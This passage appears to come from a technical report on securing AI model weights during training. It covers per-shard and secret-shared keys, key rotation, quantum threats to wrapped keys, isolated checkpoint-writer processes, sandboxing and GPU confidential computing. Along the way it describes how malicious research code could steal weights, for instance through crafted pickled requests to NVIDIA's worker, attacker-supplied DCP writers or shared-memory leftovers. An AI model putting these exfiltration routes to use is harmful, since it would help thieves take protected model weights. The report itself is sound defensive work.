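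Per-shard keys would at least limit what an attacker could decrypt with the storage credential. Each shard gets its own data key, and the service gives each rank only the keys it needs. An attacker who controls one host of eight ranks could then decrypt eight shards, or 222 GB of the 14 TB. The 504 wrapped keys add about 30 kB to a checkpoint.

Separate keys can limit each rank to its own shard only if the key service also releases them separately. In the CryptoTensors format, every tensor has its own data key, which adds about 0.25 KB per tensor. But Zhu and colleagues describe the key service sending the master key, which unwraps all the data keys, to a machine that passes the policy check. That makes sense for a customer who needs the whole model, but per-rank rights require the master key to stay in the service.

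Restarts complicate the scheme because the new ranks need parts of each other's old shards. When the example cluster loses a host, each of the 496 remaining ranks needs two old keys, and a host with eight ranks needs nine or ten. The service would have to reassign the rights as follows:

1. The scheduler tells the service which ranks will run on which hosts.
2. The service, or a trusted loader, reads the checkpoint's encrypted index and works out which old shards each new rank overlaps.
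3. The service releases those keys to the attested loader on each host and logs them.

The service can't simply accept the ranks' own loading plans. In PyTorch, the training program makes those plans, and a malicious program could list every shard as needed.

Repeated restarts can also gradually undo the limit. If the scheduler assigns ranks at random after each restart, a compromised host receives a different part of the model each time. With Lablup's 17 failures in 55 days, it would collect about a quarter of the model, though from different training steps. Assigning each host the same slices wherever possible avoids most of this exposure.

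Per-shard keys therefore help against someone who has broken into a few hosts or bribed a technician. But a lab should first stop giving keys to research code, which runs on every host.

### Secret sharing

A thief who has 450 of a checkpoint's 504 ordinary shards has 89% of the weights and might be able to replace the rest with further training. Secret sharing divides data so that anyone with fewer than the required number of shares learns nothing about it.

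The simplest version uses XOR. To split a secret *K* into three shares, the software generates two random strings *R₁* and *R₂* of the same length and calculates a third:

R₃ = K ⊕ R₁ ⊕ R₂

Combining all three shares with XOR gives *K* again. Someone with only two shares can't rule out any value of *K*, however much computing power they have, because exactly one value of the missing share would produce each possible *K*, and all those values are equally likely.

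Each share is as large as the secret, so splitting 2 TB of weights into three shares produces 6 TB of data. At the write rate Lablup measured, saving the shares would take 150 seconds, compared with 50 for the unsplit weights. Splitting a 256-bit key the same way produces 96 bytes.

The XOR version fails if anyone loses a share. Adi Shamir published a more flexible scheme in 1979. To let any two of three people recover *K*, the software picks a random number *a* and gives person *x* the value

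f(x) = K + ax (mod p)

where *p* is a prime number larger than any possible key. Two points determine a line, so for example K = 2f(1) − f(2). One point fits a line through every possible *K*. Requiring more people takes a polynomial of higher degree.

It is better to split the decryption key into shares than to split the weights. The one advantage of splitting the weights is that they would stay protected even if someone broke AES. But the shares have to be combined on the accelerators before training can use them, so this method triples the storage and protects the checkpoint only while it is stored, which AES-256 already does.

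Splitting a key into shares can also make dual authorization compatible with unattended restarts at night. Two key services, under different administrators, each hold one wrapped share of the data key. The loader sends its attestation document to both, and each service makes its own checks before releasing its share. An administrator bribed to edit one service's policy can release only that share, which is 32 random bytes and doesn't reveal the key. A restart needs both services, so if each is available 99.9% of the time, the pair is available 99.8% of the time. With three services, any two of which are enough, availability rises above 99.999%, provided they fail independently.

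The loader still ends up with the complete data key, so an attacker who compromises the loader gets the key. Threshold cryptography can at least avoid assembling the master key, because several machines use their shares jointly without combining them. Standards for this are still in progress. NIST scheduled preview talks in September and October 2026 for its call for threshold schemes.

### Losing, rotating and destroying keys

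A lab that loses its master key loses every checkpoint the key protects. For a run like Llama 3's, 21 million GPU-hours of work would depend on one 32-byte key. While the run is still going, the accelerators hold the current weights and can save them under a new key, but the lab has to notice the loss before the next failure, which on average is about three hours away. It should therefore test regularly that the loader can unwrap the latest key and decrypt one chunk. Shamir's scheme is well suited to backing up the master key. For instance, the lab could split the key among five custodians in different places, any three of whom could restore it.

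Google Cloud recommends replacing master keys regularly and after any suspected incident. Data keys don't need replacing if every save has a new one. Replacing the master key takes little computation, because the service only unwraps the small data keys and wraps them again with the new master key. The checkpoints themselves don't have to be re-encrypted, and the example run's 5,500 checkpoints would total 77 petabytes if the lab kept them all. However, an attacker who copied the old master key, the wrapped data keys and the ciphertext can still decrypt those copies after the master key is replaced.

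Envelope encryption makes it slightly tricky to retire an old checkpoint by destroying its key. The wrapped data key is stored next to the checkpoint, so anyone who copied the checkpoint probably copied the key too, and deleting the lab's copy of the key doesn't affect theirs. The lab has to destroy the master key that unwraps it, which exists only in the key service. If one master key covers the whole run, destroying it makes every checkpoint unreadable, including the ones the lab wants to keep.

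One solution is to use a separate master key for each day, shared by about 100 saves. After a week, say, the service uses a long-term key to wrap the data keys of the few checkpoints worth keeping, then destroys the daily key. The lab also has to destroy the copies of the daily key in the service's backups, or an attacker can recover it by restoring a backup.

### Ciphertext that someone decrypts years later

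Destroying a key protects a checkpoint only if nobody can calculate the key again. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a December 2 warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they are able to. A stolen checkpoint suits this strategy because the thief can keep the file indefinitely. Old weights lose commercial value as better models appear, but a model that can find software vulnerabilities or help design a weapon may stay dangerous for longer.

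AES-256 is not the weak point. Valsorda (2026), in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, argues that symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, needs no changes to resist quantum computers. He estimates that a quantum search for even a 128-bit key would need a circuit of about 2¹⁰⁶ operations, if each computation may run for roughly a decade. AI has improved attacks on AES, but only on weakened versions. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports a better attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128, but the attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts, far more than the roughly 2⁴⁰ blocks in a 14 TB checkpoint.

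The part exposed to quantum computers is a data key wrapped with older public-key cryptography, such as RSA or elliptic curves. Public-key wrapping lets a run keep saving while the key service is down, because the run needs only a public key to wrap each data key. Only the service has the private key to unwrap it. But a large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one. A thief with a copy of a checkpoint and its wrapped data key could then read the checkpoint even if the lab had destroyed the private key.

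A system whose master key is symmetric can also depend on public-key cryptography. According to its documentation, AWS allows only RSA for encrypting the copy of a data key that it sends to an attested machine. An eavesdropper who recorded that reply and stole the checkpoint might later be able to decrypt both with a quantum computer. The reply normally travels inside an encrypted connection, but this helps only if the connection uses post-quantum cryptography, which quantum computers are not expected to break.

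The best-known post-quantum standards rely on lattices, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks against the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though the panel expects it to improve. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remains confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organizations to adopt them faster.

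Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today, though not in NIST's post-quantum standards. They haven't published the details and see no immediate threat to the public, but they plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, received a briefing and advises people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected, according to a post that Tsai quotes. If RSA is affected, data keys wrapped with it could become readable before large quantum computers exist.

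For checkpoints, the simplest fix is to wrap stored data keys with a symmetric master key and use post-quantum cryptography for connections to the key service. A lab that wants public-key wrapping can follow CIRG's advice to choose the highest security level, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations and make each one easy to replace. At its highest level, ML-KEM adds only about 1.5 kB per wrapped key, or less than 9 MB for all 5,500 saves, so size is not an obstacle. Rewrapping old keys protects only the lab's own copies, so the change helps most if the lab makes it before a run begins.

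Attestation has a similar weakness. Valsorda notes that the keys behind hardware attestation aren't post-quantum, and he had heard of no progress on replacing them. An attacker who can forge an attestation document could request any data key that a key service can still unwrap. The attack can't use a master key that the lab has already taken offline or destroyed.

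## Separate writer processes: from a speed measure to a security boundary

A key service that releases keys only to a small attested loader is of little use while the training program saves and loads checkpoints itself, so a separate process has to do that work. Several training libraries can already save checkpoints from a second process, but they do it for speed. As shipped, that process doesn't protect the weights from research code.

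### Why frameworks save from a second process

In IBM tests published by PyTorch, asynchronous saving cut the average pause for a 7-billion-parameter model from 148.8 seconds to 6.3. But the background thread that writes the checkpoint still competes with training for Python's global interpreter lock.

Every Python object has a count of the references to it, and Python frees the object when the count reaches zero. Two threads changing the same count at once could corrupt it, so the standard version of Python has one lock per process, and only the thread that holds the lock can run Python code. By default, a waiting thread requests the lock after five milliseconds.

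A training program needs the lock constantly because Python code queues each operation that the GPU runs. The saving thread needs the same lock to turn tensors into bytes and to coordinate with other ranks. If it holds the lock for too long, the queue empties and the GPU sits idle. Saving in a second process avoids this because that process has its own interpreter and lock.

shayon.dev's *Understanding how GIL Affects Checkpoint Performance in PyTorch Training* (2026), an engineer's blog post, compares the methods on a single H100 GPU. The test trained a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model and saved a 7.5 GB checkpoint every five steps.

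| How the program saved | Average training step | Average staging time |
|---|---|---|
| No checkpoints | 108 ms | None |
| Blocking save | 1,878 ms | None |
| Background thread | 591 ms | 2,390 ms |
| Second process | 307 ms | 869 ms |
| Second process and pinned memory | 280 ms | 530 ms |

The lock mattered less in this test than these averages suggest. During a background write, a typical step took about 162 ms with a thread and 158 ms with a process and pinned memory, both far above 108 ms. Most of the difference between the averages came from shorter staging. The author suspects that the second process and the training program compete for processor time, but isn't sure.

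Tests on large clusters show bigger gains, though each changed two things at once. PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint: Efficient checkpointing in large-scale jobs* describes a run of Llama 3 405B on 432 H200 GPUs. An asynchronous save initially took up 18.5 seconds of training time. Reusing the plan and metadata from the previous save cut this to 5.5 seconds, and a dedicated process with pinned memory cut it to 1.5. The whole save still took about 135 seconds, nearly all of it in the background.

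The drop in background time from 436 to 67 seconds, mentioned earlier, also had two causes: Wright, Vadakkanchery and colleagues (2025), in *6x faster Async Checkpointing in PyTorch, using Cached Plans, no GIL contention*, moved saving to a second process and cached the save plans. The first save of the run still slowed training for more than seven minutes, because PyTorch had to start the second process and had no cached plan to reuse.

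If a run failed as often as Llama 3's, reducing the delay per save from 5.5 to 1.5 seconds would cut the training time lost from about 3.1% to 1.6%, by Young's formula. That reduction is larger than the 0.4 percentage points that encryption added to the loss in the earlier example. A lab therefore has good reason to save from a second process even if it doesn't care about security.

### How the existing writer processes work

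PyTorch's DCP uses a thread unless the program selects process mode. In that mode, the training program starts a second process at the first save and reuses it for later saves. The second process reads the staged tensors from shared memory, and a pipe between the processes carries only a description of the data.

The Resiliency Extension, an NVIDIA library for training runs that have to survive failures, has a persistent worker for each rank. Its source code, published by NVIDIA, handles a save as follows:

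1. The training program puts a request into a queue. The request contains a function that copies the tensors to host memory, a function that writes them to storage, and the arguments for both.
2. Python pickles the request and sends it to the worker.
3. The worker unpickles it and runs the first function. The training program waits until the copy is complete.
4. Training resumes while the worker runs the second function.
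5. When every rank's worker has finished, the training program runs a last set of functions, which write the checkpoint's index.

In this design, the worker itself copies the weights from the accelerator, using handles to the training program's GPU memory. This puts the staged copy in the worker's memory instead of the training program's, which would be useful if the two processes had different permissions.

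The library can also fork the training process to create a temporary worker for each save. A forked process starts with a copy of its parent's memory, including any credentials in it, so a lab could not start the worker with fewer secrets than the research code has. NVIDIA's code emits a warning that this mode is being phased out.

Megatron Core has a persistent worker of the same kind. NVIDIA's *core.dist_checkpointing.strategies.async_utils* describes it as a wrapper around an ordinary Python process. In JAX programs, Orbax saves from a thread inside the training process, so a lab would first have to move saving into a separate process.

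DLRover, an open-source system that manages distributed training jobs, has a feature called Flash Checkpoint that can write a checkpoint to storage after the training process has failed, and load the state from host memory once the process restarts. According to the project, recovery takes seconds. For this to work, the copy in memory and the software that writes it must outlast the training process. A secure writer must also be able to outlast the training process, but Flash Checkpoint is designed for fast recovery and returns the plaintext to the next training process without a key.

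### Why none of them is a security boundary

A boundary between two processes works only if the untrusted one can't control the other. In both PyTorch's and NVIDIA's designs, the training program controls nearly everything about the process that saves checkpoints.

| | DCP's process mode | NVIDIA's persistent worker |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The training program, at the first save | The training program, at the first save or earlier |
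| How it gets the weights | Shared memory | Handles to the training program's accelerator memory |
| What else it receives | A destination and, optionally, the caller's own writer and planner | A pickled request that includes the functions to run |
| What determines the destination | The caller | The caller, which can also supply the function that opens the file |
| User account | The training program's | The training program's |

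The pickled request is the most direct weakness. Suppose a lab gave NVIDIA's worker a decryption key and kept the key out of the training process. Malicious research code could send the worker a request whose writing function copies the key to a file, and the worker would run it because it runs whatever functions it receives. Replacing those functions with a fixed list wouldn't be enough, since unpickling a crafted request can run code before the worker can check its contents.

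DCP's interface gives the caller similar power. Gemfury's *torch / distributed / checkpoint / _async_executor.py*, a copy of PyTorch's code on a package-hosting site, shows that the caller can supply the storage writer and the planner along with the data. Both are Python objects whose methods run during a save, so an attacker can use them to send the weights elsewhere.

Even without a malicious request, a malicious package in the research environment is likely to run in the worker too, because both processes usually run the same packages. A newly started Python process doesn't inherit its parent's memory, but it imports the main program again and searches the same directories for packages.

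The worker is also exposed because it shares a user account with the training program. Linux normally lets a program read the memory of other programs running under the same account. Some distributions limit this to a program's own descendants, but the worker is a child of the training program, so the limit doesn't protect it. NVIDIA's worker lowers its processor priority, and optionally its priority for storage access, to avoid slowing down training, but it doesn't give up any permissions.

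Even with a second process, the training program still needs access to storage. In NVIDIA's design, the training program writes the index at the end of each save, so it needs permission to write to the checkpoint directory. The worker also looks for its storage credential in places it shares with the training program.

Shared memory can also leave plaintext behind after a crash. In one of its sharing modes, PyTorch gives each shared region a file name so that other processes can open it. According to PyTorch's documentation, if the processes crash or are killed, these files can stay in memory until someone deletes them or restarts the machine. PyTorch runs a small cleanup program to prevent this. The documentation describes leftover files as a waste of memory, but those left by a crash during a save also contain model weights.

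### Building a real boundary

The writer has to start independently of the research code. The host's service manager can start it before any training job begins, under its own user account and from files that research code can't change. Linux then stops the research process from reading the writer's memory or replacing its packages. Both processes still share an operating system kernel, so a kernel flaw could defeat the separation. Running the research code in its own virtual machine would add a second barrier.

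Only the writer should have a credential for checkpoint storage and access to the key service. The lab has to delete that credential from the research program's environment, and also block the research process from the checkpoint storage itself and from any service on the host that issues temporary credentials. Research code still needs to read training data, which it can do with a separate credential that gives access to nothing else.

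The two processes can communicate through a local socket and a shared staging buffer. Three requests are enough for ordinary training.

| Request | What the research program sends | What the writer returns |
|---|---|---|
| Save | The step number; each tensor's name, shape, number format and position; a block of bytes for other objects | An identifier for the save |
| Restore | A checkpoint identifier or "latest", and the rows that this rank needs | The rows and the block of bytes, in the staging buffer |
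| Status | The identifier of a save | Waiting, writing, complete or failed |

No request contains a path, a key or a function. No request deletes a checkpoint either, because the lab can have the writer handle deletion under a fixed retention rule. The writer builds each storage path itself from the run, the step and a random save identifier, so research code can't direct a save to a public bucket or overwrite another team's checkpoint.

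The research program shouldn't be able to choose its own run name either. On Linux, the writer can check which user account is at the other end of a local socket. If the scheduler gives every run its own account, the writer can use the account to look up the run and ignore any identity the program supplies.

Requests to the writer should use a simple format such as JSON, with a fixed list of fields and a maximum size. The tensors arrive as raw bytes at stated positions in the buffer, so the writer can encrypt them without PyTorch. It stores other Python objects as bytes without deserializing them, for the reasons given earlier. It should report errors as fixed codes, because storage libraries' error messages often contain addresses and sometimes temporary credentials.

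Sharing a buffer with a hostile program creates two less obvious problems:

- Research code could send a valid description of its tensors and change it after the writer has checked it. The writer should copy the description into its own memory first and then check the copy.
- Research code could shorten the buffer while the writer reads from it, which on Linux can crash the writer. The writer should create the buffer itself and lock its size before sharing it.

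Research code can also change the tensors during a save, but that only spoils the checkpoint, which it could already do by changing the weights before the save. The retention rule should therefore always keep several older checkpoints. The writer should also limit how often a run can save, since 100 unnecessary saves of the example model would fill 1.4 petabytes.

Researchers could keep using DCP if the lab supplied a custom storage back end that copies each tensor into the buffer and sends the request. This back end runs in the training process and needs no special protection, because the writer checks everything the back end sends.

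The writer needs careful review, including its request parser, its cipher, and its clients for storage and the key service. The storage client may be the largest part, since general-purpose clients support many services and depend on other packages. A client that can only read and write encrypted objects in a single storage system would be much easier to check.

### One save through the writer

Take the example cluster of 63 hosts, with one writer on each host serving its eight ranks. At step 40,000, a save works like this:

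1. Each rank copies its 28 GB from the accelerator into its part of the staging buffer. At an assumed 50 GB/s per accelerator, this takes about 0.6 seconds.
2. The rank sends the save request and goes back to training.
3. The writer identifies the run from the rank's user account. It checks that the tensors match the run's approved description and fit in the buffer.
4. When every rank has asked to save the same step, one of the writers acts as coordinator and requests a new data key. It sends the key to the other writers over encrypted connections.
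5. Each writer encrypts the data, about 6,600 chunks per rank, and sends it to storage.
6. The coordinator writes the encrypted index and records the save in the log that protects against old checkpoints. The writers then erase their copies of the key and overwrite the staging buffers.

At the write rate Lablup measured, step 5 takes almost six minutes, so each host has to encrypt only about 0.6 GB/s, well below the 4 GB/s assumed earlier. The writer could instead encrypt everything up front, which would take about a minute, and keep the ciphertext in memory until it is written to storage. This would free most of the buffer before the write finishes.

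No research process handles a key or a storage credential at any point, and malicious code can no longer turn off the encryption.

### One restore after a failure

Suppose one host fails and the scheduler restarts the training program on the other 62. The writer processes on those hosts are still running, because the training program didn't start them.

1. The new training program builds the model with empty tensors and sends a restore request for the latest checkpoint.
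2. The writer confirms that the run's standing approval covers this restart. It finds the latest save in the log.
3. It proves its identity to the key service, gets the data key and decrypts the index.
4. It works out which chunks contain the rows that each rank asked for, then fetches them, decrypts them and checks their tags.
5. It puts the rows in the staging buffer. Each rank copies about 28 GB from there into its accelerator.
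6. The writer overwrites the buffer and erases the key.

The writer has to limit what a rank can request in step 1. Otherwise, malicious code on one rank could request different rows each time and gradually collect all 14 TB. A simple rule is to cap the total a rank can request after each start at roughly its share of the checkpoint. If every rank keeps a full copy of the weights, the cap would have to be higher and would give less protection.

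The writer could also restart training almost as quickly as Flash Checkpoint without leaving plaintext in memory. It would keep the ciphertext of the last save in host memory, 222 GB per host, and request the key only for a restart. At 4 GB/s, a host could decrypt its shard in under a minute, much faster than reading the checkpoint from storage. This works best when a spare host replaces the failed one, because the remaining hosts then keep their old shards and only the spare has to fetch its shard from storage or an encrypted replica.

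### What research code can still read

An isolated writer protects stored checkpoints from research code, but not weights in use. Malicious code in the training process can still copy those weights from the accelerator at any time, and can also read the staging buffer during a save or restore.

A thief who wants the newest version of the model then has little need for the stored files. The isolated writer still protects the run's older checkpoints, the other teams' models and all the keys. It also limits the attack to the time the malicious code is running, whereas a stolen storage credential might work for months.

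The separation also makes theft easier to detect, because checkpoint traffic, which could mask a theft, now comes from a different user account than the research process. The research process does not need to send large amounts of data outside the cluster, so the lab can block or closely limit its outside connections.

Traffic between ranks is harder to restrict. Ranks exchange weights and gradients constantly, often over network hardware that bypasses the operating system for speed. The lab would have to limit these connections in the network itself, so that a rank can reach only the other ranks of its own run. A thief would then have to get the weights out another way, such as through the logs and measurements that researchers read.

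### Keeping the arrays in another process

A training program can control a run without holding the weights in its own process. In Google's Pathways, which runs JAX programs across many TPUs (Google's accelerators), one Python program controls workers on many hosts. This controller sends the workers computations to run and holds references to the arrays, while the array values stay with the workers.

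Pathways wasn't designed to protect weights from researchers, and its controller can fetch an array's contents with an ordinary JAX call. But a lab could use the same structure for a stricter system. Research code would run on a machine without accelerators, or in a container with no access to the accelerators' device files. To save a checkpoint, the controller would send the workers only references to the arrays, and the workers would pass the arrays' contents to the isolated writer. To restore one, the workers would receive the weights, and the controller would get new references.

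To make this secure, the lab would have to limit the size and type of results the controller can fetch. The system has to treat anything calculated from the weights as potentially containing them, because research code also defines the computations. It could add zero to every weight and return the result under a different name, which would get around a rule that only blocks requests for the weight arrays.

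The workers also have to run untrusted computations safely. Some frameworks let a computation call back into Python on the host, and a secure worker would have to turn this off. The compiler that prepares each computation becomes part of the trusted code base, and it is far larger than a checkpoint writer.

GPU kernels written by researchers are a particular problem because they can access any memory that the worker has made available to the accelerator, including the weights and usually the worker's pinned host memory. A malicious kernel might even take over the worker by overwriting data there. The worker therefore shouldn't hold any keys or storage credentials, and the writer should remain a separate process with its own account.

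Such a system would change how researchers work. PyTorch programs normally run one operation at a time, and a researcher can print any tensor to see what went wrong. If the program held only references, the lab would have to provide approved ways of inspecting a run. Researchers could still work normally with small models that aren't worth protecting.

### Sandboxing code that can read the data

Another approach is to let unvetted code read sensitive data but prevent it from sending that data elsewhere. Edgeless Systems, which makes confidential computing software, does this for AI inference. Its service runs other developers' inference programs, such as vLLM and NVIDIA's Triton, and has to keep them from leaking users' data.

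Edgeless considers it impractical to review these programs and include them in attestation because their developers update them often, so it runs each one in a sandbox inside an enclave. The sandbox uses gVisor, software from Google that handles a program's system calls itself instead of passing them straight to the host's kernel. According to Edgeless's documentation, the inference code can communicate only with the GPU and an encryption proxy, so it can't write user data to disk, unprotected memory or the network in plaintext.

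A lab has the same reason to sandbox research code. A sandbox for training would allow connections to the accelerator, the isolated writer and the other ranks of the same run. Sandboxing would fit existing PyTorch programs much better than moving every array into another process, because researchers could still work with tensors directly. It could also confine the workers in a system that uses references, in case a malicious kernel takes one over.

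A sandbox for training needs more openings than one for inference, however. In Edgeless's design, all output goes through the encryption proxy. But researchers have to read output during a training run, and malicious code could hide weights in it. The sandbox must also let code use the GPU driver, a large and complex program in which an attacker might find a flaw. Edgeless's documentation describes what the sandbox should prevent but gives no results from attempts to break out of it. A lab defending against a state would need to run such tests before relying on the sandbox.

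### Four designs against four adversaries

The table shows what each adversary could obtain under four designs, assuming the system encrypts the complete checkpoint, including the index, before sending it to storage. It leaves out traffic between ranks, which needs its own encryption in all four designs. None of the designs protects the weights from a compromised operating system, which can read the writer's memory as easily as the training program's.

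| Design | Malicious research code | Compromised host operating system | Storage administrator or stolen credential | Network eavesdropper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption hook in the training process | Current weights, keys and stored checkpoints | Current weights, keys and stored checkpoints | Ciphertext, or plaintext if research code turns encryption off | Ciphertext, if the connection to storage is encrypted or the hook is on |
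| Worker under the same user account | Current weights, keys and stored checkpoints | Current weights, keys and stored checkpoints | Ciphertext, or plaintext if research code turns encryption off | Ciphertext, if the connection to storage is encrypted or the worker encrypts |
| Isolated writer | Current weights, but no keys or older checkpoints | Current weights, any keys in memory and the checkpoints they open | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
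| Isolated writer, and no accelerator access for research code | Only the results that the system releases | Current weights, any keys in memory and the checkpoints they open | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |

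## Encrypting weights on the accelerator before the host can read them

The isolated writer keeps keys and old checkpoints away from research code, but it still handles plaintext weights in host memory, where a compromised operating system can read them. If the accelerator encrypted the weights itself, the host would receive only ciphertext. The SL5 draft requires accelerators that can do this, but commercial chips do only part of it so far.

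### The SL5 rule

Thiergart and colleagues require data to arrive at the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator decrypts it internally and encrypts it again before any export to memory that the host can read. Three controls in the draft define this path:

- SC-8(1) sets the order of the steps. It also requires encryption on the links between accelerators.
- SC-49 requires the accelerator, not the host, to control which parts of its memory the host can reach. Even an administrator with full privileges on the host must be unable to override this.
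- SC-28(3) requires a secure element on the accelerator that stores keys out of the host's reach.

The order matters because the host can normally read and write an accelerator's memory over PCIe, the bus that connects them. When data comes in, the accelerator must revoke the host's access before decrypting. Otherwise the host could copy the plaintext as it appears, or change the data after the accelerator has checked it. When data goes out, the accelerator must finish encrypting before it restores access, or the host could read any data still in plaintext.

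### A save and a restart under the rule

For a training checkpoint, the accelerator also needs a separate export buffer. Encrypting the weights in place would overwrite the plaintext, which training needs for its next step. With the example cluster and the chunked format described earlier, a save could work like this:

1. The research program requests a save from the isolated writer, which forwards the request to the accelerators.
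2. Each accelerator proves its identity to the key service and receives the data key in a form that only it can decrypt.
3. It encrypts a 4 MiB chunk of its weights into an export buffer that the host can't read yet.
4. Once the ciphertext and its tag are complete, it gives the host access to the buffer.
5. The writer copies the chunk into host memory. The accelerator revokes access and reuses the buffer for the next chunk.
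6. After about 6,600 chunks, training resumes and the writer sends the ciphertext to storage. One accelerator encrypts the index.

The checkpoint writer would no longer need a key. Cached staging buffers, swap space, core dumps and replicas on neighboring hosts would all contain ciphertext, so the lab would no longer have to track down every copy. A compromised host could still delete a checkpoint or keep it from being saved.

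A restart reverses the process:

1. The writer copies the encrypted chunks into the accelerator's memory.
2. The accelerator revokes the host's access to that memory.
3. It proves its identity and gets the data key.
4. It checks each chunk's tag against the run, step, tensor and offset it expects, and decrypts the chunk.
5. It keeps the host locked out for as long as the memory contains weights.

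The check against old checkpoints has to move as well, because if the writer compared the checkpoint with the log, a compromised operating system could skip the comparison and supply an old but valid save. The key service could do the check instead, by releasing only the key for the latest save unless someone has approved an older one.

### NVIDIA's confidential computing

NVIDIA's GPUs already encrypt data on its way to the host, but the plaintext reappears there. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the design by instrumenting NVIDIA's drivers on an H100. This encryption requires a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the host's operating system never has. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

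When the VM starts, the GPU driver inside it agrees on a set of session keys with the GPU. Copying a weight tensor to the host then takes three steps:

1. The GPU's copy engine, which has its own AES hardware, encrypts the tensor as it leaves the protected part of GPU memory.
2. The ciphertext goes into a staging buffer in ordinary host memory, because the GPU can't write to the VM's private memory.
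3. Software in the VM decrypts it into private memory.

The host's operator can therefore read only ciphertext, but a Python program in the VM gets an ordinary plaintext tensor. If that program saves the tensor with DCP, the checkpoint leaves the VM unencrypted unless the lab encrypts it. The ciphertext in the staging buffer can't serve as a checkpoint, because the keys needed to decrypt it last only as long as the session.

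Confidential VMs were designed for customers who trust their own software but not the cloud company that runs the server. A lab that worries about its own research code doesn't fully trust the software it runs.

| Setup | What the host's operator can read | What research code can read |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server | Weights and any keys in memory | Current weights, and any keys and checkpoints its process can open |
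| Confidential VM, with saving in the training process | Ciphertext | The same as on an ordinary server |
| Confidential VM with an isolated writer inside it | Ciphertext | Current weights, but no keys or older checkpoints |
| Accelerator that follows the SL5 rule, with research code on the host | Ciphertext | Ciphertext, and the results that the accelerator releases |

The third setup is possible with current hardware and, unlike the isolated writer alone, prevents a compromised host operating system from reading the writer's memory. But the writer and the research code still share a kernel, now the VM's, so a kernel flaw remains a risk. Gu and colleagues point out that the VM has full privileges to configure the GPU, so anyone who takes over the VM defeats the GPU's protection too.

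A planned improvement called Trusted I/O would let the GPU write directly into the VM's private memory over an encrypted PCIe link. This would remove the staging buffer and most of the delay it adds, but the weights would still arrive in the VM as plaintext.

### What confidential training costs

Until recently, NVIDIA's protection didn't fully cover training on several GPUs. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) list the B200 only with a single GPU per VM. They also list a mode for eight of the older Hopper GPUs, but according to Gu and colleagues, that mode leaves the NVLink connections between the GPUs unencrypted for speed.

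The Blackwell generation added NVLink encryption. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models on one server with eight B200s, the chip in Lablup's cluster, and changed only whether confidential mode was on.

| Model and number format | Step time, normal | Step time, confidential | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter dense model, BF16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
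| The same model, 8-bit (FP8) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The researchers attribute the whole increase to encrypted traffic between GPUs, because the arithmetic ran at full speed. They work at the company Confidential.ai, which may benefit from reporting a small increase. They didn't test whether the protection works.

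On a cluster the size of Llama 3's, training steps that took 11–13% longer would lose as much compute as leaving 1,600 to 1,900 of the 16,384 GPUs idle. Encrypting checkpoints used the equivalent of 67 GPUs. If a lab adopted confidential computing only to protect its checkpoints, most of the overhead would therefore come from things other than encrypting checkpoints, though the lab would also protect the weights in use from the host's operator.

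Copying a checkpoint to the VM is slower too. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s per GPU, because one processor core does the encryption for each GPU and adding threads doesn't help. A rank's 28 GB would take 2.8 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds at the 50 GB/s assumed earlier. Pinned memory, which normally speeds up staging, isn't available in these VMs. On the 63-host cluster, with Lablup's failure rate and asynchronous saves, the training time lost would be 0.45% by Young's formula, instead of 0.21%.

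Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported a much higher estimate in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. Training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average, and nearly 42 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model. NVIDIA hadn't released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so the researchers emulated the encryption with their own GPU programs.

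In the tested setup, each GPU held a full copy of the model, and the GPUs combined their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With *n* GPUs, this takes 2(*n* − 1) steps, and each GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another at every step. With four GPUs, each GPU therefore performs 12 cryptographic operations per batch of gradients. Training GPT-2 XL involved 142 batches per training step, or 1,704 operations per GPU. Sending fewer, larger batches cut the slowdown from nearly 42 times to about three times.

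For a lab with Blackwell GPUs, the 2026 measurements are a better guide than the emulation because they come from real hardware with encryption built into the links. The emulation also overstated the overhead for GPT-2 XL by training on one example per GPU at a time, which left little computation to overlap with communication.

Neither study measured training across many servers, where the overhead could be considerably higher. Normally, a network card reads GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this, so Asad and Grunseid expect traffic between servers to pass through both VMs and the 10 GB/s path. In many clusters, each GPU has a network link of about 50 GB/s, five times as fast as that path.

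Support also varies between chips. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for its Rubin GPUs across a whole rack at close to normal speed. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reports that Google's TPUs don't support confidential computing yet and that labs increasingly mix chips from several makers. If a model moves between chips, its weights are only as safe as they are on the least secure one.

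### Ascend-CC

Researchers have also built accelerators that don't need to trust the host's processor. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) did this for Huawei's Ascend 910A, an NPU (neural processing unit) with 32 GB of memory, by changing its firmware and supporting software. The SL5 draft cites this design as a promising model.

Ascend-CC assumes that one party owns the model, another owns the data, and a cloud company runs the machine. The two owners trust neither each other nor the cloud company. Each agrees on a secret key with the NPU, after checking a signed record of its firmware. An inference request then works as follows:

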